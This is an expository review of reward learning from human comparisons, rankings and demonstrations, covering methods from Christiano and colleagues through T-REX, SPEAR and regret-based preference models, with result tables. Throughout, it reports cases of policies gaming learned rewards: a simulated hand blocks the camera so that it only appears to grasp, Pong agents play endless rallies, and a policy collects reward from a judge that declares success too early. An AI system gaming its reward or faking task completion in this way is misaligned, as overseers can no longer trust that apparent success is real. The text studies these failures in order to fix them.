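The policy starts out acting at random. Three processes then run side by side:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour. A person marks one clip as better, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The program refits the reward model to the answers, using the Bradley–Terry loss. A tie counts as half an answer for each clip, and the program discards pairs marked "can't tell".

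Each change to the reward model changes how the policy behaves, which produces new clips to judge. Early on, a person might compare two robots that fall over immediately, and later compare two ways of running.

The program trains three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averages their predictions. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows the person the ones on which the three models disagree most. Disagreement is a crude substitute for expected information gain, and on some tasks random pairs worked better. The program also assumes that one answer in ten is random, because people sometimes get easy pairs wrong. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, such mistakes become vanishingly rare when the two clips' rewards are far apart.

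The researchers tried to make the answers the policy's only source of information about the task. They hid the score on the Atari screen and kept simulated episodes running after the robot fell over, since a sudden ending would have been a clue. They also dropped the benchmark's penalty for large motor torques, because torque isn't visible in a video. Training a real robot on video comparisons alone would therefore not discourage movements that strain its motors.

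### Seven hundred answers and a backflip

The robot tests covered eight simulated tasks, such as hopping, swimming and balancing a pole. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the comparisons between video clips, after reading a short description of good behaviour. With 700 comparisons per task, the policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on the benchmark's true reward.

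Christiano and colleagues also used a simulated teacher, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers were typically 50% to 100% as useful as the simulated ones, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were more useful. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a helpful intermediate goal.

People gave 5,500 answers for each of seven Atari games. Training on these often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated answers. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around changing the colour of blocks, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on either simulated answers or the true score. The game rewards overtaking, which a randomly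 driving policy rarely manages, but people also rewarded progress towards the next car.

Some behaviours had no true reward to compare with. One of the researchers taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the result was less elegant. Teaching by demonstration would have required someone to control the robot through a backflip. However, the evidence for the backflip is a video, and the researchers both trained the robot and judged the result.

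On the robot tasks, short clips worked much better than single images, and comparisons worked much better than exact scores, even though the scores came from the true reward and contained more information. The researchers suspect that the network had trouble with scores of very different sizes. In the Atari games, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better.

### Demonstrations alone, comparisons alone and both

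Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested demonstrations and comparisons separately and together. They used nine games, including three in which a player has to explore for a long time before scoring: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, or about 12 to 84 minutes of play.

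With demonstrations alone, the policy learned by behaviour cloning, so the study doesn't test comparisons against a reward inferred by classical IRL. With comparisons alone, the policy learned through Christiano and colleagues' loop, but with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. With both, it first copied the tester, then trained on the learned reward with the demonstrations still in its memory.

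A fourth version added automatic labels. The program paired the policy's early clips with random clips of the tester and marked the tester's as better. Ibarz and colleagues note that this is closely related to a form of IRL.

The label budgets were 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. The researchers estimated that a person could label 750 comparisons an hour, so the largest budget would take about nine hours. In most runs, however, a simulated teacher labeled the comparisons using the game score. The table gives average scores after 50 million steps with 6,800 labels.

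| Game | Tester | Comparisons alone | Both, with automatic labels | Effect of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | Not significant |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | Not significant |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | Harmful |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | Not significant |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | Large gain |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | Possibly harmful |
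| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from extra labels | 35,000 | Large gain |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | Large gain |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | Large gain |

Training on both demonstrations and comparisons beat training on demonstrations alone in eight of the nine games, and in six of those it did so at every label budget. The exception was Private Eye, where comparisons made the copied policy much worse unless the program also used automatic labels.

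Demonstrations helped most in games where points are rare. A policy that explores Montezuma's Revenge at random almost never scores, so nearly every pair of clips is tied at zero and comparing them provides little information. The tester's recordings led the policy to parts of the game where comparisons were informative. Even one fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly. On Q\*bert, 1,133 comparisons with demonstrations produced better play than 6,800 without. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

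The policies trained on both beat the tester's average only on Breakout, Enduro and Pong, the games where the tester was weak. On Enduro, copying the tester limited the policy's performance. On Breakout, the automatic labels hurt performance because the tester never used the winning strategy of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks.

Some failures came from the comparisons themselves. Because the simulated teacher never erred, its answers showed which reward was larger but little about how much larger. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the policy never learned to surface for air. The penalty for running out of air was too small to outweigh the extra time for shooting enemies, and the comparisons didn't show how much more rescuing divers was worth.

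Human contractors also labelled clips for the version with demonstrations but no automatic labels. Training on their labels gave better results than training on simulated ones only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Between 5% and 10% of their labels were mistakes, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors' attempts to be helpful caused more trouble than their mistakes. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the policy sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they rated clips lower when the player died, which the game does not penalise, and the policy became passive. Rewarding an intermediate goal had helped with Ant and Enduro, but it does harm when the policy can keep collecting that reward without finishing the task.

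### How policies exploited the learned reward

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from their best run of each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policies did not do significantly better on any game than policies trained while the reward model was still changing, and they did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

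The frozen model had learned from clips of one policy. A new policy can reach situations that nobody has judged, where the model's predictions are little more than guesses, and training favours behaviour for which those predictions are too high. In the normal loop, the exploit soon appears in the clips, an annotator marks it down and the error disappears. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen models.

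Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure when they collected all their labels at the start of training. In Pong, the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) gives the same explanation, that the model overestimates the reward in situations without feedback.

Continued labelling doesn't help if the annotator can't see the fault. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

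### PEBBLE: exploring first and updating old rewards

When a policy acts at random, a person comparing clips of it has little to choose between. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone comparing two poor clips can say which is better but not that both are bad. Their method collects a rating for each clip instead, which people found less demanding and frustrating than making comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations to get past the stage of random behavior, and Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, did so without demonstrations.

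Before the first question, PEBBLE trains the policy for 10,000 steps on a reward for novelty:

r(s) = log(distance from state s to its k-th nearest neighbour among past states)

The robot gets more reward for reaching new poses than for repeating familiar ones, so the first clips the person sees show a variety of movements.

PEBBLE's second change is to store experience and reuse it. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn from fresh experience and then discard it, which work well with a changing reward but take a huge number of steps. In PEBBLE, the stored rewards go out of date. An early reward model might give a forward lunge 1 point, and a later one, trained on more answers, might take half a point away. PEBBLE therefore recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes.

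With 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher, PEBBLE performed as well on three walking and running tasks as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues' method, reimplemented with a newer algorithm, did not perform as well as that algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six tasks for a simulated robot arm. On the four-legged robot, updating the stored rewards improved performance greatly, and exploration improved it further.

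Lee and colleagues then compared clips themselves and taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. The evidence is again a video. They also found that a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got top scores by walking on one leg, and they used 200 comparisons to teach it to walk on both. Later methods built on PEBBLE, including SkiP, which learns skills for a simulated kitchen robot.

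### From games to real robots

Robots can fail for the same reasons. A robot's policy can reach situations that nobody has judged, and an arm that moves at random will rarely complete a task, so demonstrations or exploration should help robots too.

The amounts of experience used in these experiments do not carry over to real robots. At Atari's 15 steps a second, 50 million steps would take about 39 days of continuous play in real time. A game also restarts itself and a crash does no damage, but a real robot can break something while exploiting an error in the reward, before anyone has marked the behaviour down. A simulated teacher also needs a score, which a real kitchen does not provide. The results from human teachers are therefore the better guide for robots, and on several games they were weaker than those from the simulated teacher.

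### Vision-language models as judges

Many newer systems send the queries to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and replies in text. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps PEBBLE's loop but replaces the person with such a model. The user writes one sentence about the goal, such as "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole". The program picks two images at random from the policy's experience and asks the model to describe how well each achieves the goal. It then includes that description in a second prompt, which asks the model to choose the better image or answer "no difference".

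Wang and colleagues tested this on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and carrying a glass of water. On six, the policies did at least as well as those trained with labels from the true reward. Asking the model instead for a score between 0 and 1 worked worse on all seven. On the drawer task, most of those scores were 0, so the policy had nothing to learn from. For the three robot-arm tasks, the researchers made the arm invisible so that the model would focus on the object. That is easy in a simulator, but images of a real arm would need editing.

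These models often don't choose either option. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened with pairs of frames from demonstrations. The table gives averages over five models, using a prompt that encouraged caution.

| Frames between the two images | No answer | Correct when the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
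| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

Two frames a moment apart may differ only in whether a gripper is slightly open. The models are good at recognising what a scene contains but can miss differences this small, and a cautious prompt leads them to abstain when they are unsure. *PRIMT* (2025) similarly reports that accuracy, measured against labels from human experts, rises with visual difference.

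Forcing an answer would not help much, because the guesses are biased. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested models on four robot-arm tasks and showed them each pair of images in both orders. An unbiased judge would therefore have chosen the second image about half the time, but the models chose it at least 80% of the time. Wu and colleagues saw the same tendency with the RL-VLM-F prompt and largely removed it by having the model analyse each image separately before comparing them.

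Unlike a person's "about equal" answer, a model's abstention may only mean that it could not see the difference, so RL-VLM-F and SPEAR discard those pairs. The query has still used up computing time. SPEAR therefore trains a small network to predict whether the model will answer, and picks pairs by the product

score = (predicted chance of an answer) × (expected information gain)

SPEAR needed 960 queries to reach 30% success at opening a drawer, while RL-VLM-F needed 1,640. Their counts of usable answers were much closer, at 676 and 729, so SPEAR needed fewer queries mostly because it avoided abstentions. Each query took about 30 seconds, several times longer than Christiano's contractors took to compare two clips.

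To deal with aimless early behaviour, SPEAR also has a model write a simple reward program, based for example on the distance between gripper and handle. The policy first trains on this reward until its performance stops improving, then switches to the reward learned from comparisons.

On six simulated robot-arm tasks, SPEAR's average success rate was 88.9%, compared with 65.1% for RL-VLM-F and 63.4% for a written reward program alone. PEBBLE reached 51.4% in this set-up even though its labels came from the true reward, so SPEAR's lead over PEBBLE cannot come from more accurate labels. In an ablation with a simulated judge, adding both the written reward and extra random exploration raised success from 24.8% to 88.3%, so exploration probably accounts for much of the gain.

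Wu and colleagues then trained one arm of a real Mobile ALOHA robot from scratch to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball. Training took between 12,600 and 18,200 steps of about a second each, with 500 to 720 comparisons per task. They report when each policy converged, but no success rates for the real arm. A person also had to put the object back after every 50 steps, or about 360 times for the drawer. At the contractors' pace, the same person could have answered all 720 comparisons in an hour or less.

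### What is lost when no person judges

RL-VLM-F and SPEAR count a label as correct if it favours the image with more progress towards a stated goal. This works for opening a drawer, but it leaves out wishes that the goal doesn't state, such as the students' preference for a car that drives more defensively than they do. People often discover such wishes only by watching, as when Lee and colleagues saw their robot walking on one leg. A single image shows where the drawer ended up but not how roughly the arm pulled it. On the real robot, the arm sometimes pushed too hard, and the researchers had to restrict its workspace and add a hand-written penalty for blocked movements.

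Without a person giving feedback, exploits of the reward may also go unnoticed. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using a vision-language model's judgments of whether it had succeeded. The model often reported success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the part it was supposed to assemble. The policy earned more and more predicted reward but never completed the task. More judgments from the same model would have repeated the error. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models against labels checked by people. It reports that the models' accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes, and that even small mistakes in the reward can affect what a policy learns.

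Gumbsch and colleagues corrected their model with 3 to 10 demonstrations per task, labeled at each step for whether the task was complete. A second model repeatedly rewrote the first model's instruction, and the program kept a new version only if it made the first model's output match the labels better. False alarms counted 100 times as much as misses in this comparison. Policies trained with the improved instructions did better across a range of simulated tasks, and a real robot arm learned to put a lid on a pot.

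## Ranked demonstrations and robots that outperform their demonstrators

Demonstrations helped Ibarz and colleagues' policies find points in difficult Atari games, but on Enduro, copying the tester held the policy back. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns from poor demonstrations without copying them. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, a program fits a reward to the ranking, and a policy trains on that reward. T-REX needs no further judgements during training, and its policies often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

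### Why a ranking can lead beyond the best run

Suppose a robot makes three ten-second runs that cover 1, 2 and 3 metres. Behaviour cloning on all three produces a policy that covers about 2 metres. So does maximum-entropy IRL, which adjusts its reward until the model's runs match the demonstrations on average. Training either method on the best run alone raises the target to 3 metres, but neither uses the information that 3 metres is better than 2.

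T-REX looks for a reward that ranks the three runs correctly. If the reward is w points per metre, w must be positive. A run of 5 metres then scores 5w, more than any demonstration, and reinforcement learning will search for a way to achieve it.

But other rewards also fit the ranking. A reward that subtracts a point for every metre away from the 3-metre mark gives the runs −2, −1 and 0, which is the same order, but it gives a 5-metre run −2. Whether T-REX extrapolates correctly therefore depends on the ranking, the form of the reward and the features the reward uses.

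In a follow-up, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a condition that guarantees an improvement. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the trained policy beats the demonstrator's average if

best possible score − demonstrator's average score > ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, γ is the discount, and ε_Φ is the largest difference in any feature's total between the best policy and the trained one. With γ = 0.99 and an error of up to 0.01 per state, the last term is 2 points, so the demonstrator must fall short of the best score by more than 2 points. Poor demonstrators leave more room for improvement. The condition is difficult to meet because the error must be small in *every* state, including states that no demonstration reached.

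Brown and colleagues also calculated how quickly rankings narrow down the reward. Each error-free comparison rules out the weights on one side of a plane. If the planes were random, each would remove about half of the remaining wrong weights, and seven would remove 99%. Real comparisons can be much more redundant. The three runs above give three comparisons, but each shows only that w is positive.

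### What T-REX achieved

T-REX's reward model is a neural network that scores states, so it can learn from videos without knowing the demonstrator's actions. To get more training data, T-REX cuts the ranked runs into clips and labels clips from higher-ranked runs as better than clips from lower-ranked ones. Some of these labels are wrong, because a good run can have bad moments.

Brown and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper and Ant. They took the demonstrations from a policy that was still learning and ranked them by true reward. The table gives the distance travelled. BCO is a form of behaviour cloning that works without recorded actions. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations.

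| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | BCO | GAIL | T-REX | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
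| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

GAIL also beat the best demonstration on Hopper, so imitation can sometimes outperform the demonstrator. T-REX failed on Ant with the larger set, where its reward correlated less well with the true one. The researchers also supplemented the learned reward with the benchmark's standard penalty for large motor torques, though that penalty alone did not make the robots move forward.

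*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes T-REX as a method for recovering near-optimal behaviour that is already in the data. The HalfCheetah result doesn't fit that description, because the best of the nine worst runs covered only 6% of the distance possible with the true reward. However, the T-REX policy kept the demonstrator's crawling gait and just crawled faster.

T-REX received 12 demonstrations for each of eight Atari games, which form only 66 pairs per game. Brown and colleagues first ranked the demonstrations by game score. They then showed every pair to crowd workers, collected six answers for each and used the majority answer. The scores below are from the best of three training runs.

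| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by score | Workers' accuracy | T-REX, ranked by workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

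T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with the workers' ranking. In Hopper, where the researchers created errors by swapping neighbouring demonstrations in the ranking, T-REX tolerated about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. The workers made more mistakes than that in most games, but their accuracy did not determine how well T-REX performed. It did well in Beam Rider, where the workers were 63% accurate, and badly in Pong, where they were 80% accurate.

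The Q\*bert score is weak evidence of extrapolation because the learned reward predicted the game score poorly, and the policy earned its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the reward model learned to reward long games, much as Christiano and colleagues' policy had learned to play endless rallies.

When the demonstrations came from novices instead of a half-trained policy, T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which, like Hero, involve mazes and several objectives at once.

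The ranking can even be obtained without human labels. On the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues ranked the runs by when in training the policy had produced them, assuming that later runs were better. At most levels of demonstration quality, the results were comparable to those with the true ranking.

### Rankings made by adding noise

D-REX, the method in the follow-up paper, creates a ranking from unranked demonstrations. It first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator. It then runs this policy several times, replacing a growing share ε of its actions with random ones, and ranks the runs with less noise above those with more. Finally, it applies T-REX to the ranked runs.

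If the clone picks the best action with probability β and there are many possible actions, the expected share of wrong actions is

1 − β(1 − ε)

If every random action counts as wrong, a clone that chooses correctly 60% of the time is wrong 40% of the time without noise, 70% when half its actions are random, and 100% when all of them are. Ranking demonstrations from least to most noisy is correct as long as the clone is better than chance. The calculation ignores that one mistake can lead to others, but in their tests Brown and colleagues found that performance declined almost steadily as noise increased.

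With one demonstration, D-REX raised HalfCheetah's score from 188 to 973 and Hopper's from 1,168 to 2,072. GAIL scored higher on Hopper, with 2,700. With ten demonstrations per game, D-REX beat the best demonstration in six of seven Atari games, again failing on Pong. Noisy play often ends early, so the reward model might have learned only that survival is good. To check this, the researchers trained policies with a reward of one point per time step, and D-REX did better than these policies in every game except Pong.

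D-REX's rankings are unlikely to penalize a demonstrator's bad habits, such as following other cars too closely, because D-REX ranks a clone with the same habits above noisier versions of that clone. A person ranking different drivers could place those with the habit lower.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Runs with 0%, 1% and 100% noise would produce the same spacing of rewards as runs with 0%, 50% and 100%. In ten simulated tasks, they found that performance usually falls along an S-shaped curve as noise increases. Their method estimates that curve using a reward from ordinary IRL, then trains a new reward to match the curve's values. The new reward correlated with the true reward at about 0.95, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work. On a real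 table-tennis robot, the method produced returns that were 32% faster than the user's demonstrations, with 40% more topspin.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, use differences between demonstrators instead of a ranking. Their program learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and uses this to estimate each demonstrator's skill and the chance that an action is good. A few expert answers identify which group of actions is the good one. Unlike T-REX, the program keeps updating its scores as the policy reaches new situations. In simulation, the method worked even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were optimal.

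A robot can also outperform its demonstrator without any ranking. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real robot learned to insert a plug from one demonstration that took 99 steps. A policy that succeeded in all 50 attempts needed 54 steps.

### Rewards that fit the answers for the wrong reason

In the three example runs, the robot might also have leaned further forward the further it went. A reward for leaning would then fit the ranking perfectly but produce a robot that falls forward. Researchers call this causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a similar example from the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and a policy can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

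In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how serious the problem is. They added noise to an expert policy to create runs of varying quality, then labelled 52,326 pairs using the true reward. The reward model received all the information it needed and predicted new comparisons very well, but the policies trained on it mostly failed.

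| Simulated task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these failed policies higher than the successful ones, so the rewards were at fault, not the policy training. The reaching arm folded up and spun because speed correlated slightly with reward in the training data. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the training runs approached from the front, where moving further back always brought the spoon closer to the mouth.

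Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped the reaching arm greatly but not the feeding robot, whose error involved a relevant input. Noisy answers worsened the problem. In one test where fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, adding comparisons appeared to harm the policy. Removing a relevant input was also harmful. When the reward model received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%.

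HalfCheetah was a partial exception. With the larger data sets, Tien and colleagues learned a reward roughly in line with the true one, which agrees with T-REX's result. Policies trained on the learned reward still did worse than those trained on the true reward, with a success rate of 33% against 86% for the largest data set, but the researchers attribute this mainly to the policy training. They think the learned reward was better here because the task is simple. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model receives directly. T-REX's HalfCheetah result is therefore poor evidence about a task such as feeding, where several conditions matter at once.

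New comparisons during training should reveal such errors, and Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation of the reward model only when they froze it. But in a test that Tien and colleagues call preliminary, the problem remained when they added labelled runs from the latest policy over 50 rounds. A penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse.

### Asking for the reason

A comparison shows which run is better but not why. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) present ReCouPLe, a method that adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Hirota and colleagues used sentences instead of comparisons, while ReCouPLe uses both.

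A language model turns the task description into a list of numbers θ and the reason into a list ψ. A trainable network turns each trajectory into a list φ, and the reward is φ·θ. The program then splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Each part contributes to the reward. Suppose the preferred trajectory gets 3 points from the reason and 4 from the rest, while the other gets 1 and 2. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would use the whole 4-point gap. ReCouPLe applies the loss only to the 2-point gap that comes from the reason. Its strict version also penalises the other 2-point gap, pushing it towards zero. A looser version only encourages the reason to account for more of the difference than the rest does. Both versions limit the reason's share of the total reward so the rest does not disappear.

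This formula does not link the words "the cube is larger" to the size of a cube. If the larger cube were always red, the network could associate that reason with redness and still fit every answer. The experiment made this harder by using several tasks. The larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when the robot had to place it in a bin, but the reason was the same in both tasks, so redness could not explain both sets of answers.

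Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still ranked the correct trajectory higher. They ran a similar test with misleading background colours, and another on a task with no comparisons in the training data.

| Test | Comparisons only | Reasons, strict version | Reasons, looser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, cube colours swapped | 60% | 82% | 63% |
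| Placing, cube colours swapped | 82% | 94% | 81% |
| Picking from camera images, trained on four tasks | 53% | 96% | 96% |
| Pushing, background colours swapped | 37% | 71% | 79% |
| Pushing past a wall, background colours swapped | 23% | 76% | 90% |
| New pick-and-place task | 55% | 66% | 63% |

The strict version worked best when size was the only reason, and the looser one did better with misleading backgrounds, where reasons varied. Neither helped in every case, and on a pulling task without camera images, the model trained on comparisons alone reached 91%, slightly above both versions. Policies trained on the new rewards also generally did better, including on the new task. Reasons for a quarter of the pairs were enough to reach 78% on the first test in the table.

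These experiments used a program in place of people. It wrote the reasons using the true reward, so they were always relevant. People may give vague reasons or overlook what influenced them, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. They have tested the method only in simulation.

Giving reasons would probably not have corrected the feeding robot. "The spoon is closer to the mouth" is a true and relevant reason, but if the robot approaches from the front in every run, that reason fits the faulty and correct rewards equally well.

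## What people judge when they compare two clips

A learned reward can go wrong because the training clips are too alike, as in the feeding task, or because the program misinterprets people's answers. DemPref, Christiano and colleagues' loop and T-REX all assume that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger summed reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead judge regret, which is how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available.

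The two can differ because a short clip usually stops before the task is over. Knox and colleagues give an example with two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car about to crash avoids it with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has the higher summed reward.

### Two ways to score a clip

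Regret depends on two quantities. V\*(s) is the total reward that the best policy can expect from state s onwards. Q\*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it has to take action a first. The regret of an action is the difference between them, which is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. For a whole clip,

regret(clip) = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)]

If actions have no chance outcomes, the values of the states in the middle cancel:

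regret(clip) = V\*(first state) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(last state))

The summed-reward model applies the logistic function σ to the gap R(A) − R(B). The regret model applies it to the gap in regret instead:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

Suppose a gripper moves 1 cm per step. After each step, it loses 0.1 points for every centimetre between it and the goal. In clip A, it starts 10 cm from the goal and moves straight towards it, to 9, 8 and then 7 cm away. In clip B, it starts 2 cm from the goal and drifts to 3, 2 and then 3 cm away.

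| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| V\* of the first state | −4.5 | −0.1 |
| V\* of the last state | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Regret | 0 | 1.0 |
| Chance of being preferred, summed reward | 17% | 83% |
| Chance of being preferred, regret | 73% | 27% |

Clip B has the higher summed reward only because it started closer to the goal. Its two moves away from the goal each add 0.5 to its regret.

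The models agree when two clips start in the same state, run until the task is over and involve no randomness. The choice of model therefore matters little for whole motions from a shared start, but it can matter a lot for clips of one or two seconds.

Summed reward and regret can also differ when the outcome depends on chance. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high summed reward but positive regret, because buying the ticket was a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

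### The delivery-van study

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. A move costs $1, or $2 on brick. Coins add $1 and roadblocks subtract $1. The game ends when the van reaches its destination, which earns $50, or hits a sheep, which costs $50.

The researchers recruited 143 people online, taught them the rules and showed each 40 to 50 pairs of clips, mostly three moves long. They excluded 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 usable answers.

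Because the participants had learned a known reward, the researchers could calculate both scores for every clip. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. Regret was the better predictor, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The researchers had deliberately made the best route hard to work out, so people could not always tell which clip had less regret.

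In a second analysis, limited to pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more. The summed-reward model cannot explain this tendency.

The researchers then used each model to learn a reward from the answers, without giving the program the true reward, and computed the best policy for the learned reward. With training sets of 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's policies nearly always earned more.

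About a fifth of the answers came from a second round of data collection, which the researchers added only to improve the summed-reward model's performance. Without this round, the model's policies did worse than driving at random.

The size of regret's advantage may differ on other data, because the researchers chose many pairs on which the two models disagreed. The participants were also applying a reward they had just been taught, whereas someone judging a robot's table manners would have to rely on her own wishes, which researchers can't look up to check the model's accuracy.

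### What answers based on regret reveal

Knox and colleagues also proved that answers based on regret contain enough information to recover the best policies. An optimal clip has a regret of exactly 0 and every other clip has more, so the clips at the top of the ranking show all the best actions in every state. The proof makes several assumptions:

- Every possible pair of clips of a given length appears infinitely often.
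- People choose the clip with less regret more than half the time, and split evenly on ties.
- The program can consider every possible reward and calculates regret exactly.

Answers based on summed reward have no such guarantee. They cannot reveal a hidden bonus per step when the clips are equally long, and if people make no errors, they show only the order of the outcomes. Answers based on regret avoid both problems. A bonus per step that makes avoiding the goal better than reaching it also changes which clips have the least regret.

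The second problem appears in the earlier example of the robot whose quick way to place a plate breaks it one time in ten. The quick way averages 9 points. If the slow way scores 8, every quick placement has a regret of 0, even one that breaks the plate, and the slow one has a regret of 1. If the slow way scores 9.5, it has a regret of 0 and every quick placement has a regret of 0.5. Someone who answers by regret would therefore reverse her answers between the two cases. But in the first case she would have to prefer a clip of a plate breaking to one of a safe placement, which is a lot to expect of someone watching a video.

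Regret also connects comparisons to demonstrations. No clip has less regret than an optimal demonstration, so one such demonstration is equivalent to many comparisons that it wins or ties. Under summed reward, optimal behaviour can lose, as clip A does. Ibarz and colleagues automatically labelled an expert's Atari clips as better than the policy's early ones. Those labels make more sense under regret, because a skilled player may score nothing for several seconds while getting into position.

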